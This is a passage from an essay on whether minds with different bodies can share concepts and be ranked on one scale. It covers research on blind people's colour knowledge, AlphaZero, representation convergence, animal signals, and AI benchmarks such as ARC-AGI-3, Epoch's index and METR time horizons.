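His second argument is that the simplest ideas have no close alternatives. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow worked through the first few thousand Turing machines, the simple rule-following devices that Alan Turing described in 1936. Most of the machines stopped, erased their data or repeated the same steps in a loop. All the others repeatedly made a string of symbols longer by one. Minsky sees this as the beginning of counting, and thinks that any mind that searches through simple processes will come across it early.

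He also thinks no one can alter arithmetic slightly. Suppose we leave out the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 is 5. Then 5 is an even number, 7 and 9 must be even too, and once everything works again, we have only renamed the old numbers. Or suppose we make 139 and 145 the same number. Subtracting 139 from each gives 0 = 6, so 4 + 5 is both 9 and 3.

People use systems of this last kind every day, although Minsky calls them "utterly useless for keeping track of real things". Five days after the fourth day of the week is the second day of the next, so 4 + 5 = 2. Compass directions work the same way, so turning 20 degrees clockwise from a heading of 350 leads to 10. Some alternatives to ordinary arithmetic are therefore useful, but this hardly matters for talking to aliens, since people who understand ordinary arithmetic can also learn the arithmetic of weeks.

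A more serious difficulty is that an idea's simplicity may depend on how we write it down. Minsky listed machines in Turing's format, and another format could put other machines at the top, just as the choice of programming language changes the weights in Legg and Hutter's measure. Counting by adding one symbol at a time is probably simple in most formats, but it is much less clear that the ideas of objects, causes and goals are.

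Minsky calls his own arguments "very weak". He accepts that complicated ideas can have many alternatives, and that the concerns of beings far more advanced than us may be unintelligible. His case therefore supports the claim that different agents could share a few basic concepts, but gives little reason to think one could explain a whole strategy to another. He also applies it to experience, where it fails. He suggests that the worry that my green might look like your blue is groundless, because when two meanings fit the same behaviour, one will be much more complicated than the other. But if two people's colours were swapped, neither arrangement would obviously be simpler.

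### What blind people know about colour

In 1690, John Locke told a story about a blind man who boasted that he finally understood scarlet, which he said was like the sound of a trumpet. *Aligning sensations* retells the story, which Locke used to argue that the word "scarlet" could have no meaning for someone who had never seen the colour. Psychologists have since tested this with people who have been blind from birth.

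Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, had 20 blind people and 20 sighted people sort the names of 30 animals into piles by one aspect of appearance at a time. The researchers compared how often each group put each pair of animals together. The correlation between the groups was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for skin texture, but only 0.35 for colour, where 1 would mean that both groups ranked all the pairs in the same order. When sorting by colour, sighted people put pigs with flamingos and polar bears with swans, but the blind group's piles showed no such groupings.

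Blind people seem to infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers. This method fails for colour, since pigs and flamingos are both pink but have little else in common. If blind people had instead learned about appearance by memorising descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because sighted people found colours the easiest to put into words.

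Blind people are much better at reasoning about why things have the colours they do than at naming those colours. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested both in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that only half of the 20 blind participants said bananas are usually yellow, compared with practically all of the 19 sighted ones. However, both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They reasoned in the same way about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems used for power, which no participant could have known about beforehand.

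People use the same kind of reasoning to judge how colourful a thing is likely to be. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to guess how many colours 60 manufactured objects have. Blind participants expected more colours in a book of fairy tales than in an instruction manual, and one explained that colours grab a child's attention. The blind participants' guesses had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, only somewhat lower than the 0.72 for a second sighted group.

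Blind people also know how colours relate to one another. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, they can tell that red is closer to orange than to green. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age even judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

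These experiments show that Locke was too pessimistic about sharing concepts and explaining. They don't test Nagel's claim about experience, because a person can know that red is close to orange and that stop signs are red for a reason without knowing how red looks. They are also an easy test of how bodily differences affect understanding, because the blind and sighted participants shared a language and culture and, apart from their sight, had much the same bodies. The results don't show that people and octopuses would understand each other as well.

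### Teaching grandmasters a program's ideas

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, has no body and learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It became far stronger than any person. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to find ideas in AlphaZero that were new to chess players and teach those ideas to people.

The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to chess concepts. They kept a pattern only if they could teach it to another AI program and an analysis of the games suggested that it was new to human chess. They illustrated each concept with example positions and included part of AlphaZero's search through possible continuations as an explanation. Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve some positions, studied the examples for a fixed time, and then tried new positions. All four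 did better on the new positions.

This is direct evidence that people can learn concepts from an agent whose history has almost nothing in common with theirs. But four players is a very small sample, and strong players may improve a little after studying any set of good positions. The correct answer was defined as the move AlphaZero preferred, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters predicted AlphaZero. They may have learned to predict it by grasping its concept or by forming a different one that led to the same moves.

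The researchers discarded any concepts they could not teach to another program, and AlphaZero may have others that no grandmaster could learn. The experiment is therefore evidence that people can understand some of AlphaZero's play, but it doesn't measure how much. People and AlphaZero also face the same environment, a board of 64 squares. Their moves can be written in the same notation, but no such notation exists for what an octopus does.

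### Words without a body

Language models have learned about bodies mostly from text people wrote. If concepts depend on having a body, the models should do worst with the concepts most closely tied to the senses and movement. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratings that people and four models, all now several generations old, gave about 4,400 words on 18 scales. Seven of the scales, such as how exciting a word is, had no direct connection with the senses or movement. Six were about the senses, such as how far people experience a flower by smelling it. Five asked how far people experience a thing by moving a particular part of the body, such as the torso.

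People do not agree perfectly about such things either, so the researchers used the agreement between individual people as a benchmark. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| | Not about the senses or movement (7 scales) | Senses (6 scales) | Movement (5 scales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
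| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The embodied view predicts the decline from left to right, but the top row is harder for it to explain. GPT-4 has no hands, but its ratings on the scales for touch and for the hand and arm were closer to an individual person's than another person's were. It had learned from pictures as well as text, and it improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to sight. Pictures of hands holding things may well contain information about touch.

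Xu and colleagues also mention that people may write less about movement than about other things, in which case the models' weakness came from a lack of text rather than the lack of a body. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a more recent experiment suggests that further training on some of the human ratings substantially improves a model's judgments about the senses and movement. If a model can catch up this way, its lack of a body was not a permanent barrier.

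The ratings are only indirect evidence of shared concepts, because the instructions asked the models what human beings think of each word, so a high score again shows success at prediction. Hauptman and colleagues provide a useful check, because they also gave their questions about colours to a text-only version of GPT-4. Its guesses correlated at about 0.5 with those of blind people and with those of sighted people. They then looked at how many more colours one object had than the other in each pair of similar objects, such as the two kinds of book. GPT-4 agreed fairly well with blind people about these differences (0.60) but showed no reliable agreement with sighted people (0.23). Blind and sighted people agreed with each other at 0.51. An agent that has never seen anything can thus reach many of the same answers as people who can see, though apparently in a partly different way.

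### Do AI models converge?

Minsky expected different minds to arrive at the same simple ideas. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a similar claim about AI models, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. A model turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called a *representation*. The hypothesis is that as models get better, their representations become more alike, even if one model learned from pictures and another from text, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality.

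The numbers in two models are not directly comparable, so researchers compare which inputs each model treats as similar. One measure takes the *k* inputs that are closest to a given input in each model:

overlap = (number of inputs that are among the *k* closest in both models) / *k*

and averages this over all inputs. If two models each pick five photographs as the closest to a picture of a cat, and three of the five are the same, the overlap for that picture is 0.6. Models that picked at random from 1,000 other photographs would have an average overlap of only 0.005. Another common measure, *centred kernel alignment*, compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs and gives a score between 0 and 1.

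*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. Other researchers doubt parts of the evidence, and the main critique is *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), that critique showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. For example, a model computes a new representation at each of its layers, and researchers often report the best match between any two layers. If one model has 30 layers and the other has 40, there are 1,200 pairs, and the highest of 1,200 scores will look impressive even if they are all due to chance.

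To correct for this, the critics compared the real scores with those they got after shuffling the inputs, so that one model's representation of a cat was matched with the other's representation of a teapot. The trend towards greater similarity in larger models then largely disappeared for measures of the overall pattern, but remained for the overlap between closest neighbours. Larger models may therefore be more alike in placing cats near lynxes, but not in how far they place both from teapots. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction can itself remove the trend when applied to the best score across many layers. The paper therefore treats convergence in the overall pattern as an open question.

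*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that training made models less alike, lowering their average alignment from 0.864 to 0.612. Much of the similarity seems to come from building the models in the same way. The similarity that remained after training was greatest in the stages that process the input and did not extend to the reasoning that followed. If this is right, models can sort inputs in much the same way and still follow different strategies.

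Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a loose standard makes convergence almost trivial on a small sample. If two models each use 1,000 numbers to represent 500 sentences, a linear formula can usually convert one set of representations into the other exactly, whatever the models have learned. Models of different designs generally cannot meet a standard that requires all distances between representations to match. We face the same choice of standard when we ask whether a crow and an octopus share a concept of food.

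The hypothesis bears mainly on whether agents with different bodies could share concepts, and similar representations are only a first step toward that. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns against mistaking a correlation for a representation and calls for more attention to how a system uses its internal states in a task. The models also learn from photographs and texts that people produced, usually to deal with human concerns, which limits what we could learn from comparing them with brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains also share the ideal representation, larger models should match brain activity more closely. But such a match could also come from the human origin of the data. A better test of Minsky's view would use systems that had learned from very different inputs, such as echoes or the chemistry of a reef.

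### Whales, elephants and bees

Machine learning has also renewed interest in what animals communicate. Sperm whales exchange short bursts of clicks called *codas*. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed nearly 9,000 codas from the Caribbean and found that they combine 18 rhythms with five tempos, which would give 90 patterns if whales used every combination. Whales also stretch or compress a coda slightly to match a partner, and sometimes add an extra click. In 2025 a team led by Gašper Beguš reported that the clicks also differ in sound quality, in ways that resemble human vowels. These findings help describe the signals, but they do not show what any coda means, or whether codas have meanings the way words do.

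In 2024, Michael Pardo and colleagues used a computer model to predict which elephant a call was meant for. It was right for 27.5% of 469 calls, compared with about 8% for a model trained on meaningless data. The researchers then played recorded calls to 17 elephants, who approached the loudspeaker faster and answered sooner when the call had originally been addressed to them. This suggests that elephants have something like names, a concept they share with people. However, the researchers could not identify which part of the call is the name.

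The animal code that people understand best is the honeybee's waggle dance, which Karl von Frisch decoded in the 1940s. A bee uses it to tell others where it has found food, running in a straight line on the comb while waggling its body. The angle between the run and the vertical equals the angle between the food and the sun, and each second of waggling stands for very roughly a kilometre. A two-second run at 40 degrees to the right of vertical means food about 2 kilometres away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun. In 1989 Axel Michelsen and colleagues used a mechanical bee to perform the dance, and real bees flew off in the direction it indicated.

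People can therefore predict where bees will go, explain the code and even use it, though they have no idea what dancing is like for a bee. A bee's body is much less like ours than a whale's is, so signals do not simply become harder to understand as bodies become more different. Von Frisch could put out a dish of sugar water and watch the dances change. Nobody can easily do this with whales that feed in the dark a kilometre down. The main obstacle with whales may be that researchers cannot see what the animals are responding to, a practical problem that may become smaller.

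These cases give little support to the claim that different bodies make understanding unlikely. But in all of them we still cannot know what the agent experiences, and nobody has completely understood any very different agent. If understanding an intelligence "as a whole" requires knowing its experience or understanding it completely, pluralists are probably right, but by that standard people do not understand one another as a whole either.

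### Ranking players nobody understands

Even a complete failure to explain an agent's strategy would not stop us from ranking it. Chess players have ratings that depend only on their results. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% of the available points, and a player rated 400 above about 91%. Someone who does not know how the pieces move could work out the ratings from a list of results.

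In 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, winning 28 and drawing the rest. That score of 64 out of 100 corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. Six years later, researchers described how to teach some of AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters. The ranking did not depend on whether the grandmasters learned anything.

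An observer does need to know what an agent is trying to do. In one variant of chess, the winner is the first player to lose all their pieces. Somebody who mistook a match for ordinary chess would rank the best player last. Researchers run the same risk with animals, and some may have mistaken a young chimpanzee's choice of an ally for a moral judgment. If we couldn't interpret an agent at all, a situation Davidson thought we could never recognise, we couldn't rank it, because we wouldn't know which results to count. But a rough idea of the goal is enough for a test, and it is usually far easier to get than an explanation of the strategy. People knew that bats hunted insects long before anyone knew about echolocation.

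Ranking agents by their results also doesn't show whether intelligence produced those results. Minsky uses coral animals, which build on a larger scale than the people who built the pyramids, to show that size alone is a poor guide. In his view, speed in solving new problems distinguishes intelligence. He estimates that flight took something like a trillion bird-years to evolve, while people worked out how to fly in hundreds of person-years. To rank builders by intelligence, we have to find out whether they devised their method themselves or inherited it, as homing pigeons inherit theirs. This requires only a partial explanation of how they build, so we can do it without knowing what it is like to be a coral.

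## One scale for machines and humans

Results alone don't show whether an animal devised its way of building or inherited it, or how a computer program became good at a task. The program may have practised the task millions of times, or its designers may have built in the solution. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet made this problem the starting point for a measure of intelligence that would apply to both people and machines.

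### Skill for a given amount of practice

Chollet argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data, so skill alone says little about intelligence. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a much simplified form, a system's score on one task is

skill × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

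and its intelligence is the average over many tasks. The difficulty of generalising depends on how far the test differs from what the system has already met. Suppose two people get the same mark in a Finnish exam, one after 100 hours of lessons and the other after 400. If neither knew anything relevant beforehand, the faster learner is four times as efficient. But if she already spoke Estonian, a closely related language, and this was worth 300 hours of lessons, the two are equal.

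Chollet's full definition measures knowledge and experience by the length of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general, so he chose puzzles that require very little knowledge. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on *core knowledge*, basic ideas about objects and shapes that psychologists think people have from infancy.

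The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest version, a collection of small computer games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They considered several resources that an intelligent player might save, including time, computing power and risk, but decided to count only actions, so a player doesn't lose points for thinking longer.

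The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score for each level as

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. An AI that needs 100 actions where the human figure is 10 therefore gets 1%. Later levels have more weight. But the sources disagree about the human figure. According to The Decoder, it comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says it is the median among players who completed the level. If the second-best player needs 20 actions and the median player needs 30, an AI that needs 30 scores 44% by one rule and 100% by the other.

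Even with the median as the baseline, the average person would not score 100%. If three players need 10, 20 and 40 actions, the median is 20 and their scores are 100%, 100% and 25%. The average is 75%, because the fastest player gets no bonus to offset the slowest player's low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%.

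Oldenburg and colleagues list ARC among the benchmarks that suggest a realist view of intelligence. Chollet's benchmark is less universal than this implies, because it assumes the core knowledge that people start with. A system that starts with different knowledge is at a disadvantage, and its score doesn't show how much of its failure is due to this. Chollet accepted this limitation in 2019. He thought general intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and he chose the human range.

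### The same task with different interfaces

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe wanted a test that did not start from human abilities, a project they call *universal psychometrics*. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) separates the task, which must be the same for every subject, from the *interface*, which the tester adapts to each one. For example, a person might see shapes on a screen while a program receives strings of characters. The paper mentions Stephen Hawking, who would have done badly on a conventional intelligence test because he could only communicate slowly.

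A fair interface must neither add nor hide information about the task. One way to ensure this is a one-to-one match between the pictures the person can see and the strings the program receives. However, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that converting one form into the other may take a lot of computation. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph by a fixed rule removes no information, but a person can no longer tell what is in the picture. ARC-AGI-3 raises the same difficulty, because people see a coloured image while the models in OpenAI's experiments received the 4,096 cells as text.

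Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose trying different interfaces and speeds and taking the best result. This makes sense for people such as Kate Allatt, whom others assumed to be in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. But a low score then never proves a lack of ability, since a better interface might exist. Macphail's contextual variables caused the same problem for comparisons between animals.

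They use Kolmogorov complexity to measure the difficulty of each task, so that it does not depend on how many people fail. They do not trust IQ tests for machines. In 2003 Dowe and Pritika Sanghi wrote a small program that did fairly well on many IQ tests, although nobody would have called it intelligent.

In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, ran the first trial of a universal test. They had 20 people and a simple learning program move around a few connected cells, where they could collect rewards or penalties. The program used *Q-learning*, which estimates how much reward each action brings in each situation. The people and the program did the same exercises, through interfaces suited to each, and got similar scores.

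Dowe and Hernández-Orallo do not conclude that the program was as intelligent as a person. They point out that the patterns were simple, the test did not adapt to the subject's level, and it left out social behaviour. They think the prototype test may still be universal, but that it does not measure intelligence properly.

This conclusion is sensible, but they could reach it only because they already believed that people were more intelligent than the program. Scientists often check a new instrument against what they already know. An early thermometer that showed ice as hotter than boiling water, for example, would have been useless. But such a check works only when the order is obvious beforehand, so it cannot be used to confirm that a universal test has ranked a crow and an octopus correctly.

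### One number from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines existing tests instead of designing a new one. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, introduced in 2025, gives each model a single score based on dozens of benchmarks, such as sets of mathematics problems and programming tasks. The index assumes that a model's expected result on a benchmark depends on the model's capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D*, and a number *a* for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

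expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is the formula for chess ratings in a slightly different form, with benchmarks in place of opponents. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and *a* is 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score about 73%, and a model with a capability of 130 about 27%. Epoch looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results, so it can compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they took.

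Epoch fixed the scale by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from 2025. The zero point is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable. The meaning of a point also depends on which benchmarks are included. If most of them test mathematics and programming, a model that becomes much better at interpreting pictures will gain few points.

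This index does not include people. Someone could enter a person's results as if they came from another model, but the formula would probably fit them badly because it assumes that the benchmarks have the same order of difficulty for everyone. Most people find it easy to follow what happens in a short video and hard to answer obscure chemistry questions, whereas language models have often done better on the chemistry than on the video.

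METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, includes people by making their working time the unit. It first has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and estimates how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. With *t* for the time a person needs, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

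where β is how steeply the chance falls and *h* is the model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If *h* is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance at a 15-minute task and a 20% chance at a 4-hour task. Its own working time does not matter. In March 2025 METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, at about 50 minutes. Newer models have much longer horizons, which are harder to measure because they require tasks that take people a very long time.

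Unlike Epoch's points, hours have a natural zero, so one horizon can be twice as long as another. But a model with twice the horizon is not thereby twice as intelligent, and the time a task takes depends on who does it. When METR had outside contractors fix problems in its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. A one-hour horizon measured in contractor time could therefore be only 3 to 12 minutes in maintainer time. The scale also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for machines. But a person may need all afternoon to correct the same mistake in 500 files, while a program can do it almost at once.

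### A scale based on human abilities

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and a large group of colleagues proposed a definition of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's. By their definition, an AGI matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. To make this measurable, they used the *Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory*, a widely accepted classification of human abilities based on a century of research on test scores.

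They chose ten abilities and gave each a weight of 10%:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

"A Definition of AGI" scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at about 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, because they could not learn anything lasting from their conversations.

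Equal weights are simple, but they can give very different systems the same total. A system that is perfect at nine of the ten abilities but stores no memories scores 90%, and so does one that reaches 90% of the human standard at everything. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this themselves and compare the forgetful system to a person with amnesia. The list of ten scores is therefore more informative than the total, and a pluralist could accept the list without accepting the total.

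The choice of ten abilities is harder to defend for machines. Psychologists separated them by studying which test scores rise and fall together *in people*. An ability that nearly everyone has hardly affects these correlations, and one that nobody has doesn't appear in them at all. An AI that could find its way by echoes would score no higher for it. Hendrycks and colleagues can fairly answer that they are defining human-level AI, not intelligence in general. But then a system's score measures only how much of a human mind's range it covers.

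### A general factor among language models

Researchers have looked for a general factor among language models, as Spearman did among schoolchildren. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported in 2024 that the scores of 591 models on 12 tests were all positively correlated, and that a general factor accounted for much of the pattern. In the same year, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that a single component explained about 80% of the variation among roughly 100 models on standard benchmarks. For one component to explain that much of the variation in a set of eight tests, the average correlation between the tests would have to be about 0.77. The average correlation between animals' scores on different tests was about 0.19.

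Not every study found one dominant factor. Ryan Burnell and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in 2023 and found that three factors described the results better than one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Epoch found a second dimension in its own data in 2025 and half-jokingly named it "Claudiness". Relative to their overall level, Anthropic's Claude models tended to be better at tasks that require many steps of independent action and worse at mathematics and vision.

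A strong general factor is useful for ranking models, because the ranking then depends little on how the tests are weighted. But it does not show that the models contain a single capacity. They differ mainly in size and amount of training, and more training improves almost everything at once. If psychologists tested children aged 3 to 16 together, they would also find an enormous general factor, and even shoe size would correlate with vocabulary, mostly because of age.

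Models are also less independent of one another than people are. Developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, and many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals. A sample of 600 such models may be closer to a few dozen families than to 600 separate cases. Ilić and Gignac were unsure whether their factor reflected something like intelligence or something closer to *achievement*, meaning how much a model had learned.

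Oldenburg and colleagues compare the dispute between realists and pluralists to the one about whether human *g* is a real capacity or a useful statistical artefact. Someone who accepts *g* as a real capacity in humans still needs a separate argument to apply it to machines. Practically everybody who passes a law exam can also remember what happened yesterday, so passing is good evidence of that ability in people. GPT-4 passed a bar exam but could not store new memories. Both people and models may have a general factor, but a score that predicts one set of abilities in people can predict a different set in models.

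### Conditions for a fair comparison

A test of people and machines has to separate *competence*, what a system can do, from *performance*, what it does in a particular test. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that AI researchers should take this distinction as seriously as psychologists do when they study infants and animals. An infant may know where a hidden toy is but fail to reach for it because they can't control their arms.

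Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind studied how language models and people handle nested sentences, in which one clause sits inside another. Earlier research had suggested that the models were less reliable, but the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received only the test sentences. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, which was much less guidance than the people had received, the models did better than the people had.

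It is also easy to exaggerate what people can do and then fault animals or machines for falling short, a habit the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls *anthropofabulation*. For example, the statement that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games means that people have solved every game, but a careless reader could think that every person solved every game they tried.

The same score should also mean the same thing for both groups, which psychologists call *measurement invariance*. In a simple case, a person's score depends on ability *θ* like this:

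score = *a* + *bθ*

The groups can be compared only if *a* and *b* are the same for both. Suppose that *b* is 2 for everyone, but *a* is 10 for people and 30 for models because the models have seen similar questions before. A person with an ability of 20 will score 50, while a model with the same ability will score 70. The correlations between tests may look the same in each group, so nobody would notice the problem by studying the groups separately.

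Models sometimes recognise a test. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved one of the older grid puzzles by reasoning that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. The code was correct, but the prompt had not given it or mentioned ARC. The foundation concludes that the model's training probably included a lot of ARC data. A person who had practised thousands of ARC puzzles would have the same advantage, and in Chollet's formula that practice would count as experience and lower their score.

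With the Animal-AI tests, Matthew Crosby and colleagues tried to meet many of these conditions. They built a virtual arena in which a program steers towards balls that represent food, and in 2019 they held a competition. They adapted the tests from experiments in animal psychology, such as those that require going around a barrier or finding food that has gone out of sight. Competitors knew the kinds of objects in the arena but did not see the tests in advance, so they could not train a program on the answers.

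In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 of the programs. The two groups did about equally well at basic navigation, but the children were much better at detours and at finding hidden food. The navigation tests make this result much more convincing, because if the programs had failed at everything, they might just have been bad at steering. Both groups did poorly at using tools, which may mean that those tests were difficult for reasons unrelated to tool use.

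The children still had an advantage in experience, because they had spent years looking for real objects behind real furniture, while most of the programs had learned only in the arena. The comparison is a fair test of what each group could do in 2022, but it doesn't answer Chollet's question of which would learn more from the same experience. The programs were also very different from current AI systems. A real crow can't be tested in the arena, so comparing crows with the programs requires evidence that virtual and real barriers test the same ability.

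### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a *harness* is the software around a model. It determines which tools the model can use, what the model remembers between requests, and how conversations that get too long are handled.

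ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue.

ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort:

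| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the effort setting. Astra did better at the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting with the Standard harness.

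In July, OpenAI published an experiment with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that suggests why. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long. The model still had access to recent moves and brief notes, but not to the plans behind them. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra suggest the same explanation.

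A realist can explain this by distinguishing competence from performance. The model was the same in both tests, but the Standard harness kept it from performing as well as it could. When Beck raised the strings for his gibbons, he similarly made the food easier to get without solving the problem for them. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's rule is to take the best result across different interfaces, which gives Astra a score of 99.9%.

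This reading works only if the harness does not contain part of the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. Good evidence supports this distinction. The Decoder reports that with a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the skill in that case came largely from the people who wrote the harness.

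Pluralists can answer that the model alone has no score, because it needs a harness to receive a picture of the game and press a key, and each harness produces a different result. If intelligence is a property of an agent in its context, as Barack and Jaegle argue, then 62.7% and 99.9% are the scores of two different systems. TNW similarly notes that OpenAI sells the model, but the model scored 99.9% only in combination with other software.

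However, Barack and Jaegle's specificity condition gives this answer only limited support. The hand-made harness meets the condition because it helps with only one game. Memory for past reasoning is useful for almost any long task, so it is more like the oxygen that Otto needs wherever he goes. The condition therefore puts the boundary almost where Chollet does.

How much the gap matters for ranking depends on the comparison. It does not change the order of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra leads by a wide margin in the official test with the standard interface, where Sol scored 7.8%. Astra also leads by 99.9% to 38.3% when both models keep their reasoning, although Sol's figure comes from the public games and Astra's from a set that ARC Prize does not publish.

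The order of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, is less stable. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the official test, far ahead of Sol. With OpenAI's two settings, Sol scored 38.3% and took the lead, though again on different games. According to TNW, Opus 5 then cleared every level with a harness from the chipmaker Nvidia. A pluralist could reasonably say that these results rank combinations of models and harnesses. If every model gets the best possible harness, several may reach the top of the scale, and the benchmark will no longer separate them.

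The comparison with people also depends on conditions. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described this as effectively human parity on the benchmark. With the Standard harness, the model fell well short of a full score. Neither condition exactly matches the one for people. The human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, while Astra could do so only through notes when using the Standard harness. But ARC Prize says the human players had no scratch pad, and if Astra is tested under the best available conditions, people should at least be able to take notes.

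The result also depends on counting only actions. Astra beat the median player on actions, but its run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter cost $17,332. The run didn't cover all 135 of the benchmark's games, so it cost more than $128 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players much less, about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 for each one they completed.

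## What "smarter than humans" can mean

Whether GPT-6 Astra outperformed people on ARC-AGI-3 depends on whether we count actions or cost. Calling a machine smarter than humans without naming a task seems to require a single scale for everything that minds do. Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology for *Wired*, thinks there is no such scale. He concludes in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

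### Kelly's argument and the size of machines

Kelly's argument is roughly this:

1. Intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and short-term memory, and each comes in degrees.
2. One mind can be ahead of another in some of these and behind in others.
3. So there is no ladder of intelligence with rungs above the human one.
4. So "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

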